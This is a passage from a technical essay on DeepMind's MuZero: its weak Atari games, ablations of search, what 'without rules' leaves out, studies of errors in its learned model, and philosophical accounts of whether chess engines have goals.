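A median also hides the worst results. According to the full list of scores in the supplement to *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, MuZero did worse than the human tester in six games:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | R2D2 | MuZero |
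|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 2,061 | 0 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 5,323 | 15,300 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −30,022 | −29,968 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 3,787 | 57 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 1,971 | 0.4 |

MuZero did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris, and it scored no points in 1,000 test games of Montezuma's Revenge. That game requires a long series of jumps and ladders before the player earns anything, so a program that begins with random actions may almost never see a reward. Its model can then learn to predict zero reward everywhere and be right about nearly all the play it has experienced, which leaves the search with no basis for choosing one action over another.

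### What the search and the model contribute

The team ran four further experiments to find out where MuZero's strength comes from.

The first experiment tested whether the learned model holds up in longer searches than those used in training. In Go, a training search took about a tenth of a second. The researchers gave the trained program up to 10 seconds per move, and it gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero, whose search uses the exact rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues report a total gain of more than 1,000 Elo points from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds, which they compare to the gap between a strong amateur and the strongest professional. Small errors in g could have accumulated as the search went deeper, especially since training covers only five steps, but they did not visibly weaken MuZero's play in Go at up to a hundred times the usual thinking time.

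In Atari, by contrast, longer searches raised MuZero's average score only slightly above what it achieved with the 50 simulations per action used in training. The score levelled off at around 100 simulations and then fell a little. The program did well even with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this is because the model is probably less accurate for Atari than for Go, and because the policy has already learned most of what the search could add by the end of training.

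More search during training can even lead to a worse strategy. In the shooting game Phoenix, Wu and colleagues found that a version of MuZero trained with 50 simulations stayed at the far left of the screen, out of the alien boss's line of fire. A variant trained with only two simulations, and with a different way of choosing actions, kept drifting toward the boss. It died sooner but learned to attack, which earned it a higher score. The same variant with 50 simulations did no better than ordinary MuZero, which suggests that the amount of search was the cause.

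In another test, DeepMind removed MuZero's search and replaced its loss with a standard model-free one, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. On Ms. Pac-Man, this version reached the same final score as R2D2, while full MuZero learned much faster and scored far higher. The researchers think a policy improved by search gives the network a clearer training signal than model-free targets do. The comparison covers only one game, and MuZero's lead over R2D2 in that game is among its largest.

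The last experiment, again on Ms. Pac-Man, varied the number of simulations during training from 5 to 50. All the resulting networks then played with 50. Six simulations were enough to learn an effective policy, although that is too few to try each of the game's eight possible actions once. The networks trained with more simulations learned faster and scored much higher. A search that skips actions can fail to improve on the network, but here it usually succeeded, probably because the network generalises from the actions that the search did try.

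### What "without the rules" leaves out

DeepMind announced the *Nature* paper under the title "MuZero: Mastering Go, chess, shogi and Atari without rules", and people often describe the program that way. The phrase "without rules" is accurate for the search but misleading for everything outside it. The researchers later made their own wording more careful. In 2019 they wrote that MuZero had matched AlphaZero "without any knowledge of the game rules", but in the *Nature* version of that sentence they replaced "rules" with "dynamics", meaning how one state leads to the next.

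Their comparison with AlphaZero lists three uses of the rules that MuZero's search gives up:

- **The next position.** MuZero's search gets a hidden state from g instead of a position from the rules.
- **The legal moves further down the tree.** AlphaZero removes illegal moves at every position. MuZero does so only at the root. Below it, the search could try any move on the list, but the policy soon learns to give illegal moves almost no probability, because they never occur in the games it trains on.
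- **The end of the game.** AlphaZero stops at checkmate and uses the true result. MuZero has no such test and can search straight past a checkmate. Training treats the end of a game as a state that nothing can change, so the network should go on predicting the same result for every imagined move after it.

MuZero still uses the rules of the game outside its search. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) outlines a later variant, and DeepMind adapted it from the outline of the original. One component is described as "Implements the rules of the environment". It applies each action and returns the resulting observation, the legal actions, the reward, whose turn it is, and whether the game is over. MuZero plays all its training games through this component. In chess, the component is a complete and exact implementation of the rules, which the program consults before and after every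 real move.

| Information | AlphaZero's search | MuZero's search | MuZero's real games |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible actions | Programmers | Programmers | Programmers |
| Which actions are legal now | Rules, at every position | Rules at the root, learned policy below it | Rules |
| What follows an action | Rules | Learned model | Rules |
| Whether the game is over | Rules | No check | Rules |
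| Result or points | Rules at the end, learned value before it | Learned model | Rules |
| Whose turn it is | Rules | Programmers | Rules |

The last row is easy to overlook, but the search needs to know whose turn it is to give each value the right sign. In the version of the code that ipsec posted in *Pseudocode for MuZero Unplugged*, the search gets the player to move from a record of the actions so far, not from the network, so MuZero does not have to learn that chess has two players who take turns and want opposite results.

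The legal moves at the root matter more in practice. The program removes illegal moves before it searches, so MuZero cannot play one on the real board, however badly its model misrepresents the position. All its training games are legal for the same reason, so every knight move in them follows the rules, even though MuZero is never given the rule for how a knight moves.

MuZero would probably work without this help. When a reader asked about it in the comments on *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser replied that the program also works when it is allowed to try illegal moves, because it learns that they have a low value and avoids them. Even then, something outside the program would have to recognise illegal moves and penalise them, which in chess again requires the rules.

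The reward is harder to do without than the rules. MuZero learns to predict who will win, but the environment defines winning by giving +1 for a checkmate, and it also supplies the points in Atari. If the programmers gave +1 to the side that was checkmated, the same code would learn to get checkmated, and its hidden states, policy and value would all adapt to that objective.

MuZero needs a great deal of practice in place of rules for its search. At the speed of the original games, the 20 billion frames behind each of its main Atari results amount to more than ten years of continuous play, and even the 200 million frames that Reanalyze used come to 39 days. DeepMind could generate these frames quickly because an Atari game is a program, and many copies can run at once. Practice in a factory or on a robot can't be sped up this way unless somebody first builds a simulator, which means writing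 down an approximation of the rules.

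## What MuZero's model contains and where it is wrong

MuZero's training never compares hidden states with the real board or screen, so a trained model might represent everything in the game or only the parts that affect the score. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the model for a goal it wasn't trained on.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this kind of training demands of a model. Their definition starts from a policy, meaning any rule that gives a probability to each action in each state, and a function v that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of its value. A model combines the two in a one-step calculation called a Bellman update:

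new score of s = E[ r + γ · v(s′) ]

Here r is the reward for the next action, s′ is the state that follows, γ is the discount, and E is the average over the actions the policy might take and the states they might lead to. The model simulates one step and adds the reward to the discounted score of the resulting state.

Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. They may differ in every other way, including which state they predict next.

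The larger the sets of policies and functions, the fewer models qualify. If the sets include every possibility, only a perfect model of the environment qualifies. With smaller sets, a simpler model may do just as well. When Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models in small tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, models trained for value equivalence led to better behaviour than models trained to predict the next state.

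### A lamp that never affects the reward

Suppose a robot lives in two rooms and has a lamp that is either red or green. At each step it can stay where it is, walk to the other room, or change the lamp's colour by remote control. It earns one point for every step it begins in the right-hand room, whatever the lamp's colour.

With a discount of 0.9, the right-hand room is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 to a robot that stays there. The left-hand room is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the robot needs one step to leave it. An exact model of this world has four states, one for each combination of room and colour. A smaller model has two states, one for each room, and pressing the remote control in it changes nothing.

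The table shows each action's score for a robot that starts in the left-hand room with the lamp red. The last column uses the exact model and a new goal, which gives one point for every step that begins with the lamp green.

| Action | Next state, exact model | Next state, small model | Score for the room goal, both models | Score for the lamp goal, exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Left, red | Left | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
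| Walk | Right, red | Right | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Press | Left, green | Left | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

For the room goal, the two models give the same scores, and the robot walks. They are value equivalent for any policy that ignores the lamp and any function that depends only on the room. For the lamp goal, the robot should press the remote control, but it can't work this out from the small model. That model has no green state, so no one could define the new reward in terms of its states, and the robot would have to learn a new model.

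Training permits this omission but does not require it. Grimm and colleagues prove that the exact model is value equivalent to the environment for any set of policies and functions. A network that tracks the lamp can therefore predict rewards and values as well as one that doesn't, and only limited capacity or the small penalty on large weights would favour leaving the lamp out. A model without the lamp fails at the lamp goal by definition, but only experiments can show whether a real MuZero network drops such details.

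### How much MuZero's loss guarantees

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, studied a looser condition, which requires a model to give the correct long-run value of every policy in a chosen set, even if single updates differ from those in the real environment. Many inexact models can satisfy it for all policies, and planning with any of them still leads to the best possible behaviour in the real environment.

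In a grid world of four connected rooms, the researchers found such a model in which the agent often moved diagonally, although the real environment doesn't allow that. The errors balanced out so that every policy still had the right value. The researchers also proved that if part of the state never affects the value of the policies in question, as with the lamp, a model can give that part any behaviour.

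MuZero has a much weaker guarantee. Grimm and colleagues show that a low loss limits the model's error for one policy, the one that gathered the training data. Their result applies to a simplified version of MuZero's loss and assumes that errors in the value estimates are spread fairly evenly. The proof that planning finds the best behaviour needs correct values for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state). When the researchers also trained the model to predict the values of MuZero's stored past policies, its median score on the 57 Atari games rose slightly.

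### Hidden states in a simple task

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) studied what MuZero learns in MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The real state consists of two numbers, the car's position and velocity. The researchers gave MuZero a hidden state of only four numbers and plotted it in three dimensions.

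The representation function largely recovered the real state space, although the training objective did not require this. It distorted the space so that states the car can quickly reach from one another lay close together. This recovery is only weak evidence that MuZero keeps irrelevant details, since position and velocity both affect how soon the car gets out.

The plots also showed that one real state can have two quite different hidden states. The researchers computed the hidden states of a successful run both by applying the representation function to each real state and by applying it once, then using the dynamics function for every later step. The two paths should describe the same run, but they went through different regions of the hidden space because MuZero's loss has no term that would bring them together.

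MuZero's predictions remained useful despite the mismatch. De Vries and colleagues tested the agent by letting it see the real state only once every so many steps. It still solved MountainCar when it saw one state in ten, but began to fail when it saw fewer. One version, trained with an extra term that pulled the two paths together, solved the task even with 200 steps between observations. However, they ran each version only once in this test, and the extra term did not help in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart.

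### Turning hidden states back into boards and screens

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. They did this for nine-by-nine Go, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

The decoder was trained with the rest of the network, so the loss favoured hidden states that kept the information needed to reconstruct the picture. The Atari models also had a loss term like the one that helped in MountainCar. These networks may therefore encode more information about the board or screen than an ordinary MuZero network would. They played about as well as networks without a decoder, better in some games and slightly worse in others.

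In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate after a few simulated moves and blurry after 20. Even when the dynamics function simulated the entire game from the first position, the decoded boards roughly followed the real ones to the end. In the Atari games, the decoded screens stayed close to the real ones for five steps, the number used in training, and drifted away in longer sequences. Scores and small moving objects, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pacman, were most often blurred or missing. Guei and colleagues attribute the difference from the board games to the greater visual complexity of Atari screens.

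In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even when the hidden state came directly from the real screen. The hidden state probably does contain information about the ball that the decoder didn't learn to reconstruct. A value-equivalent model needs that information to predict value, and the network scored well at the game. The ball also covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error.

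The decoded pictures were worse in all five games for positions from the beginning of training, when MuZero played badly. The network rarely saw such positions by the end of training.

### Error grows as behaviour becomes less familiar

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how well MuZero's model predicts the results of different ways of behaving. It covered 30 agents trained in Cart Pole, 30 in Lunar Lander and 20 in Breakout, although its list of settings gives only ten random seeds for Breakout. None of the three tasks involved chance.

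For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the rewards that the model predicted with the rewards the environment really gave:

error = | Σ γᵏ · (real reward at step k) − Σ γᵏ · (predicted reward at step k) |

In Cart Pole, the player earns a point for every step that the pole stays up. If the model predicts ten successful steps and the pole falls after six, the error is just under 4.

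The researchers first tested the model on MuZero's own behaviour. The model's predictions were almost perfect for the first steps but got worse with each further step, even within the five or ten steps used in training. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had gathered its training data.

They then tried all 256 possible sequences of eight actions from each state in Cart Pole, and every sequence of four actions in the other two tasks. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. This was true in all three tasks and seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because MuZero's behaviour became less varied.

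Most of those sequences are foolish, so a model's errors about them do little harm. A third test therefore used MuZero's own policies from different stages of training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about the better policies that came later. This limits planning, because a search can't discover a better way of playing if the model's estimate of its value is too low. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps.

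### Why the policy hides these errors

MuZero's search works despite such an unreliable model because of its selection rule, which gives each action a bonus of c · P · √N / (1 + n), where P is the action's probability under the policy. The policy learns to imitate earlier searches, which MuZero also used to choose the actions in its training data. Actions with a high P are therefore mostly ones the model was trained on.

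Suppose the search has visited a state 49 times, c is 1.25, and the policy gives some action a probability of 1%. If the search has never tried this action, its average counts as zero and its bonus is 1.25 × 0.01 × 7 = 0.09, so any tried action with an average of 0.5 scores higher. The bonus would reach 0.5 only after about 1,600 visits to the state. In a search of 50 simulations, the model can be completely wrong about the unlikely action without affecting the choice of move, because the search never tries that action.

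To test this explanation, He and colleagues ran the search with the learned policy and then without it, giving every action the same probability. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model, so that good value estimates could not make up for a bad model. Without the policy, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far worse than the same search with the true rules. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

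With the policy restored, planning with the learned model improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but much less than planning with the true rules did. In Breakout it never beat the policy alone. In Cart Pole searches early in training, after 2,000 steps, prediction errors were smaller on paths chosen with the policy's help than on those chosen without it.

MuZero's policy directs the search toward promising moves, as AlphaZero's does, and also keeps it in positions that the model predicts accurately. This makes MuZero's play more reliable, but it also makes the model seem more accurate than it is, because ordinary play rarely reaches the positions it predicts worst.

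### How averaging reduces the damage

Even on familiar paths, the model's errors grow as the search goes deeper. Guei and colleagues found that averaging the predictions along a line of play can compensate. Suppose a position is really worth 0.5, and the predictions along one line are 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. Each is off by at least 0.1, but their average is 0.475. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 imagined steps gave a much lower error than a single prediction, presumably because the model sometimes overrated and sometimes underrated the position.

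The search does not correct the hidden states, and averaging cancels errors only when some predictions are too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made almost no difference because the predictions were consistently too high or consistently too low. The error stayed within a narrow range, however, and the agent still played almost perfectly. Guei and colleagues also argue mathematically that MCTS will eventually find the best move, but the argument holds only if the average error shrinks toward zero, which they observed in some games but did not prove.

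The model also works surprisingly well on impossible positions. In a Gomoku search, the researchers found moves onto occupied points and moves made after one side had won. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry, but the predicted winner remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, so searching beyond a win usually did little harm.

Larger searches improved MuZero's play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, its scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Errors probably accumulated deeper in the tree, and a search that large also has enough visits to try actions to which the policy gives a low probability.

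### How much planning helps

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured what MuZero gains from its search at each stage. The eight tasks were Ms. Pacman, Hero (another Atari game), Minipacman (a small version of Ms. Pacman), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, nine-by-nine Go, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body.

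MuZero uses search to compute its training targets and to choose actions both during and after training. The researchers switched off each of these three uses separately and scored the results on a scale where an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

| Training targets | Actions during training | Actions after training | Median strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of look-ahead | Policy alone | Policy alone | 46.7% |
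| Full search | Policy alone | Policy alone | 68.5% |
| One step of look-ahead | Full search | Policy alone | 66.7% |
| Full search | Full search | Policy alone | 90.3% |
| Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

Search helps mostly during training, when it provides better targets and more useful experience. Search after training added less than ten points to the median and was crucial only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. Even in training, deep search was often unnecessary, and looking just two steps ahead gave reasonable results in Go and Sokoban.

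The researchers also replaced the learned model in trained agents with the true simulator, which raised the median score by only about two percentage points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but there the simulator had information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. Despite the small median gain, He and colleagues found a large gap between the learned model and the true rules once they removed the value network. With a good policy and good value estimates, the agent seems to depend little on the model in familiar situations, so the model's errors rarely matter there.

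The value estimates have a similar weakness. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action without using the policy, performance collapsed even with the true simulator. The value network was probably unreliable for states that follow unlikely actions, and breadth-first search visits many of them.

One experiment tested whether planning helps in new surroundings by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then putting them in mazes of a different kind. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. Searching with the true simulator helped somewhat more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. Agents using it still scored far below agents trained directly on the new mazes, because an accurate model was not enough when the policy and value estimates didn't suit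 those mazes.

### What else the model could be used for

If programmers changed AlphaZero's goal in chess to getting checkmated, it would need a new policy and new value estimates. Its environment model would need no changes, because the hand-coded rules give the right position after any legal move, however bad.

MuZero would have more to relearn. Its hidden states might still describe the whole board, since almost any piece can affect who wins and the decoder experiments show that a dynamics function can follow a board game well. But MuZero learned from games in which both sides tried to win. The new objective requires moves that such players avoid, and He and colleagues' results suggest that the model would be least accurate for those moves. In an Atari game, where many things on the screen never affect the score, the model might also lack information needed for a new goal.

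MuZero's model is therefore closer to a model of one game, scored one way and played in a particular style, than to a general description of its environment. None of these researchers gave a trained MuZero a new objective, so their work doesn't show how much of the model would carry over to one.

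## In what sense an engine has a goal

Researchers agree that Deep Blue, AlphaZero and MuZero each maximise a number, but they disagree about whether that amounts to having a goal.

### Where each engine keeps its objective

| Engine | What the search maximises | Where the number comes from in a match | What shaped it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Score of the leaves | Hand-written evaluation function, with an extreme score for checkmate | Programmers and grandmasters, mostly by hand |
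| AlphaZero | Predicted result | Value network, or the rules if the game is over | Results of self-play games |
| MuZero | Predicted rewards plus predicted value | Learned model | Real rewards and results, and MuZero's own searches |

A checkmate scores higher than anything Deep Blue's evaluation function can produce, so the search prefers a forced mate to any gain in pieces. But most leaves are not checkmates, so the engine follows the evaluation score even when that score has little to do with winning. Stockfish, for example, rated a drawn fortress +7.

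The influences in the last column stop when training ends. A trained AlphaZero receives no +1 for winning a match, and its weights are the same whether it wins or loses. The essay *Chess bots do not have goals* gives this as one reason to doubt that a chess program is "trying to win". The reason is weak, because the search still compares predicted results before every move. Deep Blue's search also maximised a score, even though Deep Blue never learned from rewards.

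If someone reversed the reward for checkmate after training, MuZero's search would still favor moves toward checkmate until further training changed its predictions. AlphaZero's search would use the reversed reward for positions where the game has ended and the old predictions for all other positions.

### Four test cases

The accounts of goals below are easier to compare on a fixed set of situations:

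| Situation | A person who wants to win | An engine |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent blocks a plan | Looks for another way to win | Searches again and plays the best remaining line |
| The opponent makes an illegal move | Objects or claims the game | Has no legal position to search; Stockfish 19 prints an error message and exits |
| Somebody overturns the board | Protests and sets the pieces up again | Keeps its record of the position and waits for a move |
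| There is a chance of more games | May ask for a rematch | Has no move that would arrange one and no score for having one |

If somebody swaps two pieces and enters the new position, the engine simply searches from there, provided the position is legal.

Two engines come slightly closer to having further play as a goal. Deep Blue's "contempt" table changed the value of a draw according to the state of the match, so later games could affect its moves, but its programmers supplied the adjustment. In Atari games that award points for as long as the player survives, MuZero's search can gain reward by prolonging the current game, but not by starting another.

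### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance, in contrast to the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which predicts from how a thing is designed to work.

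Nobody could predict Stockfish's next move by calculating the currents in its processor, and following its code by hand would mean carrying out the whole search. We can make quick and useful predictions by assuming that it wants to win and plays well, for example that it will take an undefended queen. In the cases of the illegal move, the overturned board and the rematch, the same assumption would lead us to expect protests and requests that Stockfish never makes. The design stance works better in these cases, since anyone who knows what the program can receive and send can tell that it will do nothing.

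The blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025) rejects talk of goals altogether. It describes a computer as a machine that follows simple instructions, and it treats goal-oriented behaviour as a property of training, not as evidence of "independent agency". One reader asked in reply whether the intentional stance might still be the better model for some AI systems. Another asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. The two sides can agree about every instruction a chess engine executes and every move it plays, but still disagree about whether describing the engine in terms of instructions rules out describing it in terms of goals. Dennett thinks it doesn't.

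In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explains why such predictions are unusual. He could not guess Garry Kasparov's next move against a weaker grandmaster, and he would guess the same move for either player. Yet he could confidently predict that the final position would be a win for Kasparov. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport may not know any of the turns in advance but still knows where the car will end up.

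The same is true of Stockfish against any human player. The prediction assumes something about what the engine is steering toward and about how well it steers. One assumption can fail while the other holds, as happened with KataGo. Anyone who had watched it beat professionals would have expected it to beat the cyclic adversary, but it nearly always lost. They would have overestimated its ability, but its search was still choosing moves for their predicted chance of winning.

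One reader objected that a pinball also follows an unpredictable path to a predictable end, although gravity is not intelligent. Replies pointed out that an observer can predict the pinball just by knowing how it behaves at each bumper, and that it comes to rest somewhere else if something blocks the hole. Predicting Kasparov requires knowing what he is trying to achieve, because he chooses each move for its effect on how the game ends. An engine does the same when it sacrifices its queen to force checkmate five moves later.

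Another reader pointed out that a thermostat allows the same kind of prediction. It keeps a room at 20°C, but nobody can say when the heating will switch on without knowing the weather and the number of people in the room. This objection is better than the pinball one because a thermostat corrects for disturbances. It suggests that a predictable outcome reached by unpredictable steps is a sign of control in general, and skilled planning is only one kind of control.

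### Wanting despite obstacles

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about feelings or internal states. A blender does not want to blend apples in this sense, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

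Soares counts chess programs as having a little of this kind of wanting. A program that wins whatever moves its opponent makes reliably steers the board into positions where the opponent is checkmated.

A reader objected that a chess program would do nothing to stop him if he flipped the board, swapped pieces or refused to make its moves for it. He argued that either the program wants to win in Soares's sense, in which case a system's wanting something is no guide to how it behaves in the real world, or it doesn't, in which case a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything. Another reader answered that the program wants to win only within the space it operates in.

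Soares can accept the first half of the dilemma, since he treats wanting as a matter of degree. The only obstacles a chess engine overcomes are its opponent's legal moves, though these vary enormously. Soares's main claim is about tasks in a large world full of surprises, where a system that can't deal with unfamiliar obstacles will fail. The rules of chess exclude unfamiliar obstacles, so chess is not a counterexample. But the objection does show that a system can plan at a superhuman level in one setting and be completely passive outside it.

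### Preferring one outcome to another

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a much less demanding definition. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, and nothing forces it to have that preference rather than the opposite one. A chess-playing AI qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, does not qualify if its training only makes its probabilities match the data. It does qualify if its builders make one category count twice as much as another, because that gives it a preference.

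Under this definition, the preference enters AlphaZero through its search, which favours moves with a higher predicted result for the side to move. Its value network is like the unbiased classifier, because training pushes it toward accurate predictions rather than high ones. Ruoss and colleagues' searchless program is divided in the same way. Its network only predicts how well each move will turn out, and a separate one-line rule plays the move with the highest prediction. If the rule picked the lowest prediction instead, the program would play to lose, with no change to the network.

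Bengio and colleagues add that a goal-directed system needs some lasting state that records which outcome it prefers. For an engine, the rule that higher scores are better is enough, and it stays fixed from game to game.

Bengio and colleagues treat a system's goal-directedness as separate from its intelligence and its possible actions, and they hold that dangerous agency requires all three. On this account, an engine's preferences need not extend beyond the board, so it can have a goal even if it does nothing when somebody overturns the board.

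### The case against goals

*Chess bots do not have goals* treats the same failure as decisive. It accepts that a chess program optimises for winning, or something close to it, among valid moves, but denies that "trying to win" still describes the program once real-world actions are considered. A chess program doesn't insist that it has won when its opponent breaks the rules, try to frustrate human opponents or look for more games.

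Some of the essay's details do not fit every engine. It says a chess program does not know that successive boards belong to the same game, but MuZero's chess network receives the last 100 positions.

The essay's central argument is that training on chess can't distinguish between three aims: to win this game, to win as many games as possible this year, and to make the opponent give up by any available means. A program that can only play legal moves would choose much the same moves for all three, so nothing in its training would lead it to pursue any of them in the wider world. The essay adds that any part of the network devoted to the wider world would be wasted, because it would not improve the program's chess.

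This argument is convincing for engines that take in only positions and output only moves. It leaves open whether the program has a goal that covers only the board. In the discussion below the essay, its writer explains that he counts a system as goal-oriented if a simple description accounts for its choices. "Trying to win" accounts for the program's choices on the board but not for its behavior in the real world, where it ignores many actions that would help it win.

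A MIRI staff member replied that chess systems are safe because they have few possible actions, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". He had worked on *The Problem*, the MIRI text that the essay criticises, and said it used chess only to show that machines can outperform people at a cognitive task and pursue one goal through a long game. He said he had never heard anyone at MIRI claim that enough optimisation would make a chess program dangerous.

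### Selection and control

The accounts so far are based mainly on an engine's behaviour, but Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, considers how a system works internally. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible plans or actions according to some objective. He calls the search's criterion "an objective of sorts" because so much selection goes into satisfying it. Deep Blue, AlphaZero and MuZero all meet this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search.

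Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimiser" covers two different things. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each, and output the best one it finds, as when an algorithm tests thousands of settings for a network and keeps the best. A control process follows only one path through the world, and every step affects the outcome. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't try several routes and then choose the one that hits.

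A chess engine is a controller in the game, because it can't take back a bad move. It chooses each move by running a selection process, which compares many lines of play in its model. Demski notes that running a selection process inside a controller is the best way known to make the controller very powerful.

KataGo lost to the cyclic adversary even though its search found moves that its network rated highly. It therefore failed as a controller, which has to get a good outcome in reality, though it succeeded as a selector, which only has to find the option its model rates highest.

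Every simulation takes time, so the search has to act partly as a controller and choose well which line to examine next. In AlphaZero and MuZero, the selection rule makes this choice.

The distinction matters most for a program without search. Ruoss and colleagues' program plays at grandmaster level against people on Lichess, so it is clearly an effective controller. But it scores each legal move only once, which makes it at most a very shallow selector. A policy network that outputs a move directly has no explicit search at all. It might still be an optimiser in Hubinger's sense if the look-ahead found inside Leela's network amounted to a search, but the experiments did not establish that. Demski thinks that systems become agent-like somewhere before they contain a search, so on his view the policy network can be agent-like too.

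### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They choose a possible goal, written as a utility function U that scores each outcome, and calculate how much better that goal predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does.

To get predictions from a goal, they imagine agents that pursue it with every possible degree of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, such an agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to

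exp( β · expected utility of a )

where β measures competence. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the agent chooses the best action more and more reliably. The measure uses the β that predicts the real system best:

MEG = highest average, over all β, of [ log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1 / number of possible actions) ]

For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

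Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and it goes toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best β predicts that it will do so with probability 0.8, and the average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

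Nobody seems to have calculated MEG for a chess engine, but in simple cases its value follows from the definition. One such case is a position with 35 legal moves, where both sides play perfectly afterwards and the utility is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The engine always plays a winning move if one exists.

| Winning moves among the 35 | MEG for the decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | log 35 = 3.56 |
| 7 | log(35/7) = 1.61 |
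| 35 | log(35/35) = 0 |

If every move wins, winning is no evidence that the engine was aiming to win. MacDermott and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world, where an agent's score for reaching a goal region fell as they made the region larger. Over a chess game of forty moves a side, the highest possible score is 40 × 3.56, or about 142. An engine would reach that score only if every position it faced had a single best move and it always played that move. A real engine would score lower, but its score for winning should still be far above zero.

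MEG allows a negative β, so an engine built to lose could score as highly with respect to winning as one built to win. The measure detects that a system is directed at the result, but not whether it is directed toward winning or losing. MacDermott and colleagues mention that multiplying by a sign would fix this. Bengio and colleagues' definition, by contrast, depends on which outcome the system prefers.

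MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for anything its decisions can't affect. If nothing an engine does can influence whether there will be a rematch, its MEG for rematches is zero. In practice, its moves may have some influence, because a person who keeps losing may stop playing. The engine could then get a positive score for driving opponents away, just because winning does so. Another of their theorems shows that if the moves affect the opponent's willingness to play only through the result of the game, the score for that willingness can't exceed the score for the result.

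The measure depends heavily on which outcomes someone chooses to examine. An engine that always plays the same move in the same position gets the maximum score when the outcomes examined are its own moves, since some utility function rewards exactly those moves. The score also depends on the situations the system meets. The goal of winning should predict KataGo's moves better in ordinary games than in games against the cyclic adversary, though the network is the same. The calculation requires trying out different policies, which the rules of chess make easy, but chess has far too many positions for an exact result, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' experiments used a grid of 40 squares.

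*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from either behaviour or internal states. There is some support for this, since two observers who examine different outcomes will get different scores for the same engine. But once they agree on the outcomes and the situations, the definition allows only one correct score. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and they warn that a low score does not prove that a system has no goal.

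### Disagreements about words and about behaviour

Applied to the four test cases, the accounts give these verdicts:

| Account | When the opponent blocks a plan | Illegal move, overturned board, more games |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett and Yudkowsky | Wanting to win predicts what the engine does | It predicts nothing useful |
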